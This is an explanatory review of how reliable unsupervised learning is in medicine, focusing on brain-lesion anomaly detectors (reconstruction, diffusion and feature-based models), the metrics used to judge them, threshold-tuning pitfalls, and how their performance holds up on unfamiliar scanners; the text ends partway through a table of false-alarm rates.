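# Reliability of Unsupervised Learning in Medical Imaging, Drug Safety and Brain-Machine Interfaces

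## What is unsupervised learning, and why is its output hard to check?

Unsupervised learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program looks for structure in unlabelled data. Experts don't have to outline the tumour on each scan or confirm the diagnosis in each record, and their time is often the scarcest resource in medicine. Researchers have used unsupervised learning, mostly in first demonstrations, to find lesions in brain scans, sort heart patients into groups, pick out possible drug side effects and keep brain-machine interfaces working from day to day. Without labels, however, it is hard to tell whether the output is right.

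### Learning with and without answers

In supervised learning, every training example comes with the right answer. Deo (2015), in *Machine Learning in Medicine*, says the example cardiologists see most often is the automated reading of electrocardiograms. The program trains on many tracings, each labeled with a diagnosis from a fixed list, and adjusts itself until its answers match the labels.

In unsupervised learning, the program gets data without labels. Deo gives the example of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that varies widely between patients. Doctors could take biopsies from people with unexplained acute heart failure, count the kinds of immune cell in each sample, and have a program search for recurring mixtures. Each mixture might reflect a different mechanism and call for a different treatment. Deo warns that a supervised model that predicts who dies could miss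 these groups completely, because it sorts patients only by risk.

Self-supervised learning takes its answers from the data. A program hides a patch of a brain scan, predicts the patch from the rest of the image, and compares the prediction with the original. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists this as a separate category in its glossary of digital health terms. Here it makes more sense to treat it as a kind of unsupervised learning, because nobody supplies a medical answer. Mahé, Bannier and colleagues (2026) also classed it as unsupervised in *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging*, their review of 33 studies of brain-lesion detection.

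### Four jobs

The first job is to flag what looks abnormal in a brain scan. Developers train a model on scans of healthy people so that it learns what normal anatomy looks like and how much it varies. From a patient's scan, the model produces an anomaly map, an image that gives each point a score for how far it departs from normal. Points that score above a chosen threshold count as suspect.

Heart research uses the same family of methods to group patients or measure hearts. Clustering divides patients by similarity, with no predefined groups. Other models compress a scan into latent variables, which summarise the image but are not measured directly. *Transcending the Annotation Bottleneck* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes one model that reduces moving heart scans to 182 latent variables.

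Drug safety teams use large collections of reports and health records that list the drugs people took and the medical events that followed. Nobody has marked which drug caused which event. An unsupervised model searches for drug-event pairs that stand out from the rest of the data. Each pair it finds is at most a safety signal, meaning a suspected link that needs investigation.

A brain-machine interface lets a person move a cursor or produce text through recorded brain activity. A decoder turns the recordings into commands, but it slowly becomes less accurate because electrodes shift and neurons drop in and out of the recording. The decoder is usually recalibrated in a session where the user attempts movements on instruction, so the engineers know which movement the user intended. Unsupervised recalibration tries to correct the decoder without such a session, using only the new recordings.

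### The test that comes with labels

Developers test a supervised model by setting some labelled cases aside, training it on the rest, and comparing its answers with the held-out labels. Deo insists that these test cases play no part in any earlier step, including the choice of which measurements to use. In its glossary, the FDA also calls for this independence and separates test data from tuning data, which developers use to compare candidate models and settings.

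With labels to hand, each case falls into one of four boxes: true positive (TP, diseased and flagged), false negative (FN, diseased and missed), false positive (FP, healthy and flagged) and true negative (TN, healthy and left alone). The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of diseased cases that the model flags
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of healthy cases that it flags
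- positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged cases that have the disease
- Dice score = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), counted over the points of a scan, which gives the overlap between the predicted lesion and the true one, from 0 to 1

Positive predictive value matters most to the person reading the alarms, and it depends heavily on how rare the disease is. Suppose a hospital runs a detector on 1,000 scans, 1% of which contain a lesion. With 90% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate, the detector flags nine of the ten scans with lesions and 99 of the 990 healthy ones. A radiologist who opens all 108 flagged scans finds a lesion in nine, a positive predictive value of about 8%.

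On 500 scans with lesions and 500 without, the same detector flags 450 of the first group and 50 of the second, so its positive predictive value rises to 90%. Balanced test sets like this are common in research. For example, *AUCp* (Siddiquee, Rafsani and colleagues, 2026) tested chest X-ray detectors on 1,000 normal and 1,000 abnormal images. Such test sets are reasonable for comparing methods, but they don't show the workload in a clinic. At 1% prevalence, the detector in the example would need a false positive rate of about 0.9% for half of its alarms to be true.

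The Dice score can mislead in a similar way, because it depends on lesion size. A model that finds every point of a 5,000-point tumour and wrongly marks 150 other points scores 0.99. If the lesion has only 50 points and the model finds them all, the same 150 mistakes give a score of 0.40.

Many studies also report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC does not depend on choosing a threshold or on how common the disease is, so a detector with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms when the disease is rare.

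### A better training score, a worse medical answer

An unsupervised model is trained to improve a score that developers can compute on new data without labels, but this score does not measure whether the medical answer is correct. Many brain-lesion models, for example, learn to compress and rebuild healthy scans, and their score is the reconstruction error, the difference between the original and rebuilt images. Developers hope the model will rebuild a diseased brain as a healthy one, so that the lesion shows up in the difference. But a model flexible enough to rebuild every detail may also rebuild the lesion, which then does not show up.

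Senellart, Solal and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the reconstruction-detection trade-off in VAE-based unsupervised anomaly detection*, measured the trade-off between reconstructing healthy scans accurately and detecting disease. They trained models on 545 PET scans, images of the brain's sugar use, from 302 healthy people. They then tested the models on scans of other healthy people in which they had artificially lowered the signal in the pattern typical of Alzheimer's disease, so the right answer was known. One setting controlled how tightly a model had to compress what it learned. The loosest of the four values in their main comparison gave the lowest reconstruction error on healthy scans, 1.14 against 1.26 for the tightest (in thousandths). A developer who chose the model with the lowest reconstruction error would therefore have chosen the one with the worst detection, with a Dice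 score of 0.49 against 0.54 on the milder simulated disease.

The gap is modest and the lesions were simulated. When Senellart and colleagues tested the models on 50 real patients and 50 healthy people, judging only whether a whole scan looked abnormal, all of them had an AUC of about 0.81. The simulated-lesion experiment therefore shows that the two goals can diverge, but how much that harms real patients is still unknown.

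Siddiquee and colleagues found the same mismatch in models that generate images. Developers often keep the version of such a model whose images score as most realistic on a standard measure, the Fréchet inception distance. Across four sets of Alzheimer's and headache scans, the correlation between that measure and the true AUC was only 0.32 to 0.57. Longer training can also make a model worse. On one set of brain-tumour images, a self-supervised method called CutPaste ended training with an AUC of 0.22, which means that it usually ranked tumours as more normal than healthy tissue. A version saved earlier in the same run had reached 0.83.

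A common score for clustering, the silhouette index, takes each patient's average distance *a* to the rest of their group and average distance *b* to the nearest other group, and computes (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*). Tight, well-separated groups score close to 1. *A review of model evaluation metrics for machine learning in genetics* points out that the index cannot show whether the groups reflect the trait under study or something else that varies in the population, such as ancestry or sex. For example, two well-separated clusters of patients might just be men and women.

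For drug reports, the mismatch comes from the illnesses people take medicines for. A diabetes drug will appear alongside the complications of diabetes far more often than chance would predict, whether or not it causes them. In a brain-machine interface, engineers can transform today's recordings so that their overall statistics match those from the day the decoder was trained, and still get the directions wrong. If the user reaches equally often towards eight targets in a circle, the pattern of activity can look much the same when rotated by an eighth of a turn, so the statistics could match very closely while every movement goes to the neighbouring target.

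### Where the labels come back

Few studies avoid labels altogether, and "unsupervised" usually describes only the training step. Even training often depends on labels. For example, a model of healthy anatomy needs healthy scans, and somebody has to decide which scans are healthy. Senellart and colleagues used scans from people whom a research database had classed as cognitively normal throughout a three-year period. The studies that Mahé and colleagues reviewed were inconsistent in reporting how healthy scans were screened.

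Choosing a model's settings is also hard without labels. *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested seven kinds of label-free rule for choosing among 297 combinations of outlier detector and settings on 39 datasets. The three rules that earlier researchers had designed for this purpose did no better than a random pick. The other four, which favour models that agree with one another, beat chance but only matched a single well-known detector, the isolation forest. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) still rates the benefit of such rules as limited. Settings are no easier to choose for clustering. In *Unsupervised Phenotyping of Atrial Fibrillation Using Variational Autoencoders*, four standard scores favoured four different numbers of groups.

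Many developers therefore tune on a small labelled set, which makes the method partly supervised. *Towards Modality-Agnostic Medical Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) warns that abnormal cases are so scarce that the same ones can easily end up in both tuning and testing, and that settings tuned on a small, noisy set may overfit to it.

Siddiquee and colleagues propose a way round this. They label every scan in an unlabelled pool as abnormal and the healthy training scans as normal, then compute a "pseudo-AUC" from these partly false labels. Their proof that this works assumes far more known healthy scans than healthy scans hidden in the pool. Their Alzheimer's experiment did not meet that assumption. The pool held 385 healthy scans and the training set 501, so 43% of all the healthy scans were mislabelled. Yet the pseudo-AUC followed the true AUC closely, with a correlation of about 0.96.

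This can work because, if the healthy scans in the pool get the same sort of scores as those in the training set, they pull every candidate model's result towards 0.5 in the same proportion, which preserves the ranking. The ranking can fail if the pool comes from a different scanner. A model that reacts to the scanner would then separate the two sets perfectly and rank first without having learned anything about disease. Siddiquee and colleagues consider a model that calls all the pooled scans abnormal, and rule it out by assuming that the training set covers every normal feature, but that assumption is in doubt in a new hospital.

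Measuring how well a threshold works also requires labels. Mahé and colleagues found several studies that had chosen whichever threshold gave the best Dice score on the test set. That score is an upper bound, because a clinic would not have the right answers when choosing its threshold. A developer can instead set the threshold from healthy scans alone, for example at the anomaly score that 95% of healthy points fall below. This fixes the false positive rate for similar scans but leaves the sensitivity unknown.

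To judge the result, researchers have to compare it with information from outside the model. They need an expert's outlines to check lesion maps, and later outcomes to check patient groups. Deo's team, for example, checked whether its clusters of heart-failure patients helped to predict survival. Checking drug signals requires a list of side effects already confirmed or ruled out, and checking a decoder requires trials in which the engineers know what the user was trying to do.

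### From a first result to a dependable one

Much of the published work is proof of principle, meaning a first demonstration that a method can work, usually on one dataset and under favourable conditions. Getting the method to work more widely is harder because hospitals use different scanners and see different patients, and recording habits change. Any such difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift. Researchers can measure its effect directly through external validation, in which they test the unchanged model, with the same threshold, on data from other places, devices or people. Mahé and colleagues list limited external validation among the main weaknesses of brain-lesion research, and *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) found no algorithm that combined adequate detection with robustness to such shifts.

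Stability is a separate property that researchers can check without labels. A result is stable to the degree that it reappears when the sample, the settings or the random seed (the arbitrary number that fixes a model's starting point) changes. Senellart and colleagues trained one model design 30 times, changing only the seed, and its ability to restore a healthy image from a diseased one varied widely between runs.

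A stable result can still be an artefact of the method. *Clinical phenotypes and risk stratification for limb-threatening outcomes in acute compartment syndrome* sorted patients with dangerous pressure in a limb into five groups, then repeated the clustering on 30 random subsamples. The investigators measured agreement between groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. The median agreement was 0.77, which is fairly good, but it fell to 0.003 when they grouped the same patients with a different clustering algorithm. They concluded that the five groups were exploratory patterns and should not be treated as fixed biological subtypes.

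## How can a model that has seen only healthy brains find a lesion?

Most of these detectors compare a patient's scan with a healthy version of the same brain. Few patients have a scan from before they fell ill, so a model has to generate the healthy version. This approach, called reconstruction, was the most common among the 89 studies that Behrendt, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) collected in *A review of deep learning-based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in brain MRI*. Other detectors work without a generated image, either by comparing features of the scan with stored features of healthy scans or by using a network trained on artificial lesions.

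### Rebuild, subtract, threshold

A reconstruction detector works in five steps:

1. Developers train a model to rebuild scans of healthy people until the rebuilt scans closely match the originals.
2. The model rebuilds a new patient's scan.
3. A program subtracts the rebuilt scan from the original, point by point.
4. The program smooths the result and deletes specks that are too small to be believable lesions.
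5. It flags every point where the remaining difference exceeds a threshold.

The difference at each point is the residual. If *x* is the brightness of a point in the scan and *x̂* its brightness in the rebuilt version, then

*r* = |*x* − *x̂*|

and the residuals of all the points together form the anomaly map. To score a whole scan, developers usually take the largest residual or the average. The average can hide a small lesion. In a slice of 128 × 128 points, a 50-point lesion with a residual of 0.5 raises the average by only 0.0015.

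The method assumes that a model trained only on healthy scans cannot properly rebuild an anomaly, as Baur, Denner and colleagues (2020) spelled out in *Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images*. The model must also rebuild everything else faithfully, because any mistake shows up when the rebuilt scan is subtracted from the original.

Behrendt and colleagues deliberately mixed abnormal scans into the healthy training set to test the effect. Even a small share of abnormal scans severely impaired detection. Discarding the scans with the largest reconstruction errors during training limited the damage but also removed some scans that experts had labelled healthy.

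### Autoencoders and variational autoencoders

An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses a scan into a short list of latent variables, and a decoder, which rebuilds the scan from that list. Training minimises the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt scan. In *What do we learn?*, for example, Bercea, Rueckert and Schnabel (2022) compressed chest X-rays of 16,384 points into 128 numbers. That is too few to store a copy of the image, so the network has to rely on what healthy images have in common. *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (2024) supports this design with a mathematical argument that detection improves as the latent variables carry less information.

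The narrow passage loses detail, so rebuilt scans tend to be blurry. Some developers add skip connections, which carry fine detail directly from the encoder to the decoder but can also carry the lesion.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) changes what the encoder produces. For each latent variable it gives a mean μ and a spread σ instead of a single number, and the decoder works from a random draw. Training then minimises

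reconstruction error + ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

where the sum runs over the latent variables. The second term is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1, and a variable with a mean of 2 and a spread of 1 adds 2 to the total. This penalty crowds the healthy scans into one region of the latent space. Developers hope that the decoder will turn any point in that region into a plausible healthy brain, even when the point came from a diseased scan. Some also use the penalty as a second anomaly score, since an unusual scan may end up far from the crowd. VAEs still blur, and tightening the penalty makes the blur worse. This is the trade-off between reconstruction and detection that Senellart and colleagues measured.

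### Diffusion models and the choice of noise

A diffusion model does not squeeze the scan at all. During training, a program adds random noise to healthy scans and a network learns to predict the noise so that it can be taken out again. The noisy version is

√*a* · scan + √(1 − *a*) · noise

where *a* runs from nearly 1 (hardly any noise) to nearly 0 (almost nothing else). To examine a patient, developers add noise up to some chosen level and let the network remove it in steps. The network fills in whatever the noise has hidden with what it learned from healthy brains. The lesion should be among the things hidden.

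If too little noise is added, the lesion remains visible and the network restores it, but too much noise hides where this patient's folds and fluid spaces lie, so the network produces a healthy brain that doesn't match the patient's. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee (2026) write in *MIRTO* that diffusion models tend to make one of these two errors.

No single setting works for every lesion, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a lesion is brighter than its surroundings by 0.4, on a scale where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. At *a* = 0.9 its contrast shrinks to 0.38 and the noise is 0.32, so a few points are enough to detect it. At *a* = 0.1 the contrast is 0.13 and the noise is 0.95, which hides any single point. Averaging over a 400-point tumour cuts the noise twentyfold, to about 0.05, and makes the tumour detectable again. But averaging over a nine-point piece of a fold with the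 same contrast only cuts the noise to 0.32, so fine anatomy disappears before a large lesion does.

Coarser noise is one solution, because neighbouring points then share the same disturbance and averaging them no longer helps preserve the lesion. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee also tested two models that receive a compressed description of the patient's scan while they remove the noise, which helps them keep the scan's overall brightness. AutoDDPM regenerates only the regions that look suspicious and keeps the rest of the original. If it fails to mark a lesion as suspicious, the lesion stays in the rebuilt scan and subtraction cannot reveal it.

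Despite these refinements, Mahé and colleagues found in their review that no family of models performed best across diseases. The review included nine autoencoder studies, nine VAE studies, 11 diffusion studies and four studies of generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that a second cannot distinguish from real ones.

### Comparing features with a memory bank

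Feature-based methods compare descriptions of image patches and never rebuild the scan. AnomalyDINO, one of the four methods that Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee tested, uses DINOv2, a network that learned to describe images from unlabelled photographs. Nobody trains it further on brains. The network turns each patch of a healthy slice into a list of numbers, its features, and a program stores these lists in a memory bank. For a new patient, the program looks up the most similar healthy patch for each of the patient's patches:

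score = smallest value of (1 − cosine similarity) over the whole bank

Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A patch with a near-identical healthy counterpart gets an anomaly score of about 0, and the score rises as the best match gets worse.

This avoids the blur and misplaced folds of a rebuilt image, but the bank needs a good match for every kind of healthy tissue, because a normal variation missing from it looks like disease. The maps are also coarse. The DINOv2 version in AnomalyDINO uses patches of 14 × 14 pixels, so at the image's original size, a lesion of 4 × 4 pixels fills only 8% of one patch.

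Other feature methods fit a statistical distribution to the healthy features and score a new scan by its distance from the centre. In student–teacher methods, one network learns to imitate another on healthy scans only, and the anomaly map shows where their outputs differ. *Unsupervised Pathology Detection* (Lagogiannis, Meissen and colleagues, 2023) compared many kinds of detector in a common framework, and the feature-based ones performed best. Many of these came from factory inspection, where they were used to spot defects in otherwise identical products.

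### Training on artificial lesions

A program can also add fake lesions to healthy scans and train a network to outline them. Because the location of each fake is known exactly, no expert has to outline lesions for the training. The simplest version pastes a patch from one image into another, while newer versions blend the patch in so that its edges don't reveal it. At test time the network outlines whatever resembles the fakes it was trained on.

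This is self-supervised learning, but the designers still guess what lesions look like, and the detector can be only as general as that guess.

Denoising autoencoders show how much the guess about what a lesion looks like matters. *Denoising Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI* (Kascenas, Pugeault and O'Neil, 2022) added coarse, blotchy noise to scans and trained a network to remove it. When given patients' scans with no added noise, the network removed tumours as if they were blotches. It matched or beat far more complicated models on bright tumours.

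MRI scanners produce several kinds of image of the same brain. Many lesions are bright on T2 images and on FLAIR images, which suppress the signal from free fluid. On T1 images, which show anatomy clearly, lesions are often dark or barely visible. In the experiments of *IterMask2* (2024), the denoising autoencoder did well on FLAIR and T2 but could not beat the other baselines on T1. Even with noise matched to the tumour's brightness, the autoencoder did worse than IterMask2, which gradually shrinks a mask over the suspect area. IterMask2's Dice score was 15.4% better on T1 images taken with a contrast agent and 0.5% better on FLAIR.

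Bercea, Rueckert and Schnabel consider denoising autoencoders closer to supervised methods for this reason. In their chest X-ray experiments, the denoising autoencoder had the highest AUC for COVID-19, 0.95. However, it missed a lung that disease had almost entirely filled, because the damage looked nothing like the noise it had learned to remove.

### Does the model return a healthy brain?

The best-known challenge to the first assumption comes from that same study, *What Do AEs Learn?* (2023), which used chest X-rays and so bears on brains only by analogy. The researchers trained autoencoders on X-rays and then gave them images of other things, such as hands, head scans and handwritten digits. A "spatial" autoencoder, whose latent variables keep the layout of the image, reproduced these very well, whereas a model that could produce only what it had learned would have turned each of them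 into something like a chest X-ray.

The anomaly scores did little to reveal this. The spatial autoencoder, which was trained on 8,154 healthy X-rays, still distinguished foreign pictures from X-rays with an AUC of at least 0.92, perhaps because the pictures differed in overall brightness or background. But it separated healthy lungs from diseased ones with an AUC of 0.56, barely above chance. The ordinary VAE did worse than chance, with AUCs of 0.45 for COVID-19 and 0.40 for other lung opacities.

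Bercea and colleagues traced both failures to the depth of the network and called the problem the "curse of resolution". A shallow autoencoder copies everything, including the disease. A deep one learns what a chest X-ray looks like, and will even turn a photograph of a celebrity into one, but it loses the ribs and other small details, so every healthy rib leaves a residual. The first failure also occurs in brain scans. Behrendt and colleagues describe two teams whose spatial autoencoders reconstructed the lesions.

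The larger test came in brains. Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection*, trained 14 models on healthy T1 scans and scored the rebuilt images directly, with three measures:

- the Restoration Quality Index, for how closely a rebuilt healthy scan resembles the original
- the Anomaly to Healthy Index, for how close a set of rebuilt patient scans comes to a set of healthy ones
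- a conservation and correction index, for whether the model changes the lesion and leaves the rest alone

A model that copies its input does very well on the first measure and badly on the others. The plain autoencoder did this and found only 25 of 171 annotated abnormalities. The VAE found 90 and AutoDDPM 159. The test was lenient, since an abnormality counted as found if the model flagged a tenth of the points inside the expert's box. Outlining lesions precisely was much harder. On stroke lesions, the best model had an average Dice score of 0.22, even with the threshold that worked best on the test scans.

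Across the 14 models, higher scores on the three measures went with better detection. Some of that agreement arises because the third measure rewards a large difference between the original and rebuilt scans inside the expert's outline and a small difference outside it. An anomaly map needs the same pattern to find a lesion, so this measure and detection should rise together almost by definition. The measure also requires expert outlines, so a developer without labels cannot use it.

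The same researchers asked 16 radiologists, 13 of them still in training, to rate the realism of 180 images each, without knowing which were real. Real scans scored only slightly higher than generated ones, and AutoDDPM's images often passed as real. The ratings agreed very closely with the first measure and somewhat less closely with the second. But the radiologists saw each image without the original beside it, so they could not judge whether a realistic image of a healthy brain still showed the patient's own brain.

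### Does the difference mark disease?

Even a healthy, realistic rebuilt brain can give a misleading difference image. Here is a made-up example on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), in which the model has rebuilt the edge of one fold a single point too far to the left:

| Place in the slice | Scan | Rebuilt | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy white matter | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Faint lesion in white matter | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
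| Edge of the misplaced fold | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The model has correctly replaced the lesion with normal tissue. But the harmless fold has a residual seven times as large as the lesion's, because the fold's edge separates dark fluid from bright tissue. Any threshold low enough to catch the lesion therefore also flags the fold.

Smoothing helps somewhat. A median filter replaces each point with the middle value of the nine points in a 3 × 3 square around it. The fold's error is a strip one point wide, which fills only three of the nine, so the filter removes it. A lesion five points across survives. But a lesion of 2 × 2 points fills only four of the nine and disappears, while a fold error two points wide fills six and stays.

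Deformable autoencoders deal with the misplaced fold more directly. After rebuilding the scan, they estimate a small shift for every point and bend the rebuilt image to fit the patient's scan. In the chest X-ray study, removing this step lowered the AUC for COVID-19 from 0.87 to 0.73. The bending must be limited, because a model that could bend the image freely might also make it match the disease.

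Alzheimer's disease shrinks brain tissue, which may leave nothing unusually bright or dark to subtract. *Unsupervised Analysis of Alzheimer's Disease Signatures using 3D Deformable Autoencoders* (Avci et al., 2024) uses the bending to detect the disease. It adds a second, unlimited bending step and looks for places where the image has to fold over itself to fit, a sign of lost tissue. The method detected the disease with an AUC of 0.80.

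Some differences are real but have nothing to do with disease. In the chest X-rays, printed text and implanted devices often left much larger residuals than small areas of disease. In brains, enlarged fluid spaces are common in old age but worrying in a young adult, so the same residual can mean different things in different patients.

Labels can make a map look better or worse than it is. When Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues compared their measures with detection of each condition, models that rebuilt brains better did worse on one of them, clouded sinuses. A neuroradiologist found no visible sign of disease in those cases. The sinuses lie near the skull, where false alarms are common, so the weaker models' false alarms had probably been counted as correct detections. For large strokes, the labels made good maps look worse. Experts often outline the whole affected region, including healthy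 tissue inside it, so a model that changed only the damaged part overlapped less with the outline.

### How far does brightness alone get?

A detector may not need a model of healthy anatomy if many lesions are simply bright. In *Challenging Current Semi-Supervised Anomaly Segmentation Methods for Brain MRI*, Meissen, Kaissis and Rueckert (2021) put a threshold on the raw FLAIR image and got better Dice scores than several learned models on tumours and multiple sclerosis lesions. (They say "semi-supervised" because somebody has to know that the training scans are healthy.) In *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of 30 methods, the same kind of baseline came second for tumours on FLAIR scans, ahead of diffusion-based models.

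The baseline takes one line of arithmetic. In the version that Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee used, each point gets the score

(brightness − average brightness of the brain) / standard deviation of brightness in the brain

and a point two standard deviations above the average, for example, scores 2. There is nothing to train and no healthy scans to collect. On the other hand, the method cannot see a lesion that isn't bright. Old strokes on T1 images, for example, often look like the fluid around the brain.

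A model can therefore score well on bright tumours without having learned much anatomy, so a good score is weak evidence that it would find subtle or dark lesions, and finding those is the reason for modelling healthy brains.

A fair comparison between a model and a brightness threshold must also use the same kind of image for both. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee gave their four models only T2 images and tested them on 312 people with brain tumours. They evaluated the brightness of the T2 images in the same way as the models' anomaly maps. They also evaluated FLAIR brightness, but only as a reference for how much a single kind of image can reveal, because the models were not given FLAIR images.

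## How well do lesion detectors hold up on new scanners and patients?

Lesion detectors lose some accuracy on unfamiliar scanners and far more when the lesions are small. They also raise more false alarms in older people and in men. The most detailed evidence comes from *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, a benchmark that Alexander Frotscher, Christian Baumgartner and Thomas Wolfers published in December 2025. Evidence from clinical settings is more limited. Two studies from 2022 showed radiologists the output of detectors trained on normal head CT scans, but both used stored scans instead of following new patients.

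### Eight detectors on the same scans

Frotscher and colleagues trained eight detectors on scans of healthy people aged 6 to 89, from six scanners. They trained one version of each detector on 2,976 T1 scans and another on 2,972 T2 scans, then tested them on 2,221 T1 and 1,262 T2 scans. Some test scans came from healthy people and the rest from patients with brain tumours, old strokes, multiple sclerosis or white matter hyperintensities, which are small bright spots common in older brains.

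Four of the detectors rebuild the scan and four work with features. These are the ones that matter most for the results:

- Disyre learns to remove artificial lesions of varying shape, texture and brightness in a series of small steps, much as a diffusion model removes noise.
- ANDi is a diffusion model that combines the errors from many noise levels.
- FAE is an autoencoder that rebuilds features of the scan instead of its brightness.
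- PatchCore compares patches with a memory bank of healthy ones.

The table gives their average Dice scores, with thresholds that the team fixed before the test.

| Lesions and images | Disyre | ANDi | FAE | PatchCore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, T2 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Tumours, T1 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Strokes, T1, known scanners | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Strokes, T1, unseen scanners | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
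| Multiple sclerosis, T2 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| White matter hyperintensities, T1 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Disyre did best overall and ANDi came second, but FAE was clearly ahead on T1 images of tumours. The kind of lesion mattered more than the choice of detector. Even Disyre's score fell from 0.65 on tumours to 0.17 on multiple sclerosis. A detector that found half of all the lesion points would score 0.17 if only one in ten of the points it flagged belonged to a lesion.

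Bercea and colleagues saw the same dependence on size in their stroke experiment. PHANES, the model that outlined strokes best on average, had a Dice score of 0.54 on large strokes and 0.06 on small ones. For comparison, supervised models now routinely score above 0.90 on the main public series of tumour scans, according to Mahé and colleagues.

Two details make the ranking less certain. Frotscher designed ANDi, although the team reduced the risk of bias by inviting the other methods' developers to check the code. Disyre also prepares its training images in its own way, including bending, mirroring and changing their brightness. Disyre performed worse when the team removed this step, but they did not try the same preparation on the other detectors, so some of Disyre's lead may come from the preparation rather than its design.

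The result also reverses the earlier comparison by Lagogiannis and colleagues, in which feature-based methods performed best. Frotscher and colleagues attribute the reversal to rapid progress in reconstruction methods since then.

### Tuning the threshold on the test scans

Many studies report the Dice score at whichever threshold works best on the test scans, which is an upper bound on the score from a threshold chosen beforehand. The best threshold scores higher partly because it fits the quirks of those particular scans, and partly because it is tuned to the disease in them, since a test set usually contains only one type of lesion.

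In this made-up example, a detector has two possible thresholds:

| Dice score | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour scans | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Multiple sclerosis scans | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.275 | 0.325 |

A researcher who tunes the threshold separately on each set will report scores of 0.60 for tumours and 0.20 for multiple sclerosis. A clinic doesn't know which disease a new patient has, so it needs one threshold for everybody. It would choose a threshold of 0.3, which has the better average, but would then score only 0.05 on multiple sclerosis.

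Frotscher and colleagues avoided this by setting aside about 10% of the patients in each lesion collection, 92 scans in all. They chose the threshold with the best average Dice score on those scans and applied it unchanged to the rest. They also reported the best score any threshold could have given on the test scans. On T2 images of tumours, Disyre's score was almost identical with either threshold. On T2 images of multiple sclerosis, PatchCore scored 0.015 with the threshold chosen in advance, compared with 0.058 with the best possible one.

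The mix of scans probably explains why results fell most for small lesions. Judging by the sizes of the collections, about 78 of the 92 scans showed tumours or strokes, so a threshold that worked well on average mainly suited large lesions.

This procedure is fair but not unsupervised. Experts had outlined the lesions in the 92 scans, and Frotscher and colleagues acknowledge that using them departs from unsupervised learning. They also used these scans to choose each detector's settings and when to stop training. Many detectors did best on them well before training finished, such as ANDi, whose best version came after 30,000 of 100,000 steps. A hospital without outlined lesions could not have made these choices, so the benchmark measures what the detectors achieve with help from a small labelled set.

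Tuning on test scans is still common. In the review by Mahé and colleagues, 28 studies reported a Dice score. Ten of them picked the threshold that gave the best result on the test set, ten picked it using separate validation scans, and eight used a fixed threshold or a formula. Test-set tuning became more frequent after 2022, which makes newer methods look better than older ones for reasons unrelated to their design.

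Even a threshold chosen on separate scans can distort a comparison between detectors. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee found a significant difference in Dice score between methods when they used thresholds from validation scans, but the difference disappeared when they compared the methods at the same volume of false positives on the test scans. The apparent advantage came from how the thresholds carried over to new scans.

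### Known and unseen scanners

Frotscher and colleagues tested the effect of scanners using ATLAS, a public collection of T1 scans from stroke patients. They separated the 262 scans from scanners that had also supplied training images from the 227 from scanners that had not. Large lesions are easier to outline, which could confuse scanner effects with lesion size. They therefore sorted the patients into four bands by total lesion volume and compared known with unseen scanners within each band.

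In the largest-lesion band, three of the four reconstruction methods (Disyre, ANDi and IterMask2) did significantly worse on unseen scanners than on known ones. The feature-based methods were mostly unaffected, though FAE did worse in the two middle bands. Across all strokes, average Dice scores on unseen scanners were about a quarter lower for ANDi and about a tenth lower for Disyre.

PatchCore, a feature-based method, scored about the same on known and unseen scanners, but it scored only 0.15 on the known ones. Disyre scored 0.38 on unseen scanners, about twice as high as any feature-based method scored on known ones, so a stable score alone doesn't make feature-based methods the safer choice for a new hospital.

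The performance gap between known and unseen scanners also narrowed for small lesions, partly because no detector did well on them. In a statistical test of both factors, lesion volume affected all eight detectors, while the scanner affected only ANDi and Disyre.

The team matched patients only on lesion volume, so differences in age or stroke location between the two scanner groups may also have affected the results. Training excluded scans from the "unseen" group, but the published counts imply that about 15 of the 92 scans used to set the threshold came from it. Installing a detector on a new hospital scanner would be a harder test, because the threshold would also be untested there.

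### False alarms in healthy people

The researchers also ran the detectors, with the same fixed thresholds, on scans from three groups of healthy people. One group of 92 was scanned under conditions similar to those of the training scans. The other two came from an older international collection, with 105 people scanned at a magnetic field strength of 3 tesla and 139 at 1.5 tesla, which gave poorer images. The table shows the share of healthy points that four detectors wrongly flagged on T1 images.

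| Detector | Familiar conditions | Other scanners, 3 tesla | Other scanners, 1.5 tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disyre | 0.04% | 0.20% | 0.08% |
| ANDi | 0.38% | 0.58% | 0.48% |
| PatchCore | 0.03% | 0.47% | 1.84% |
| IterMask2 | 1.7% | 14.2% | 16.0% |

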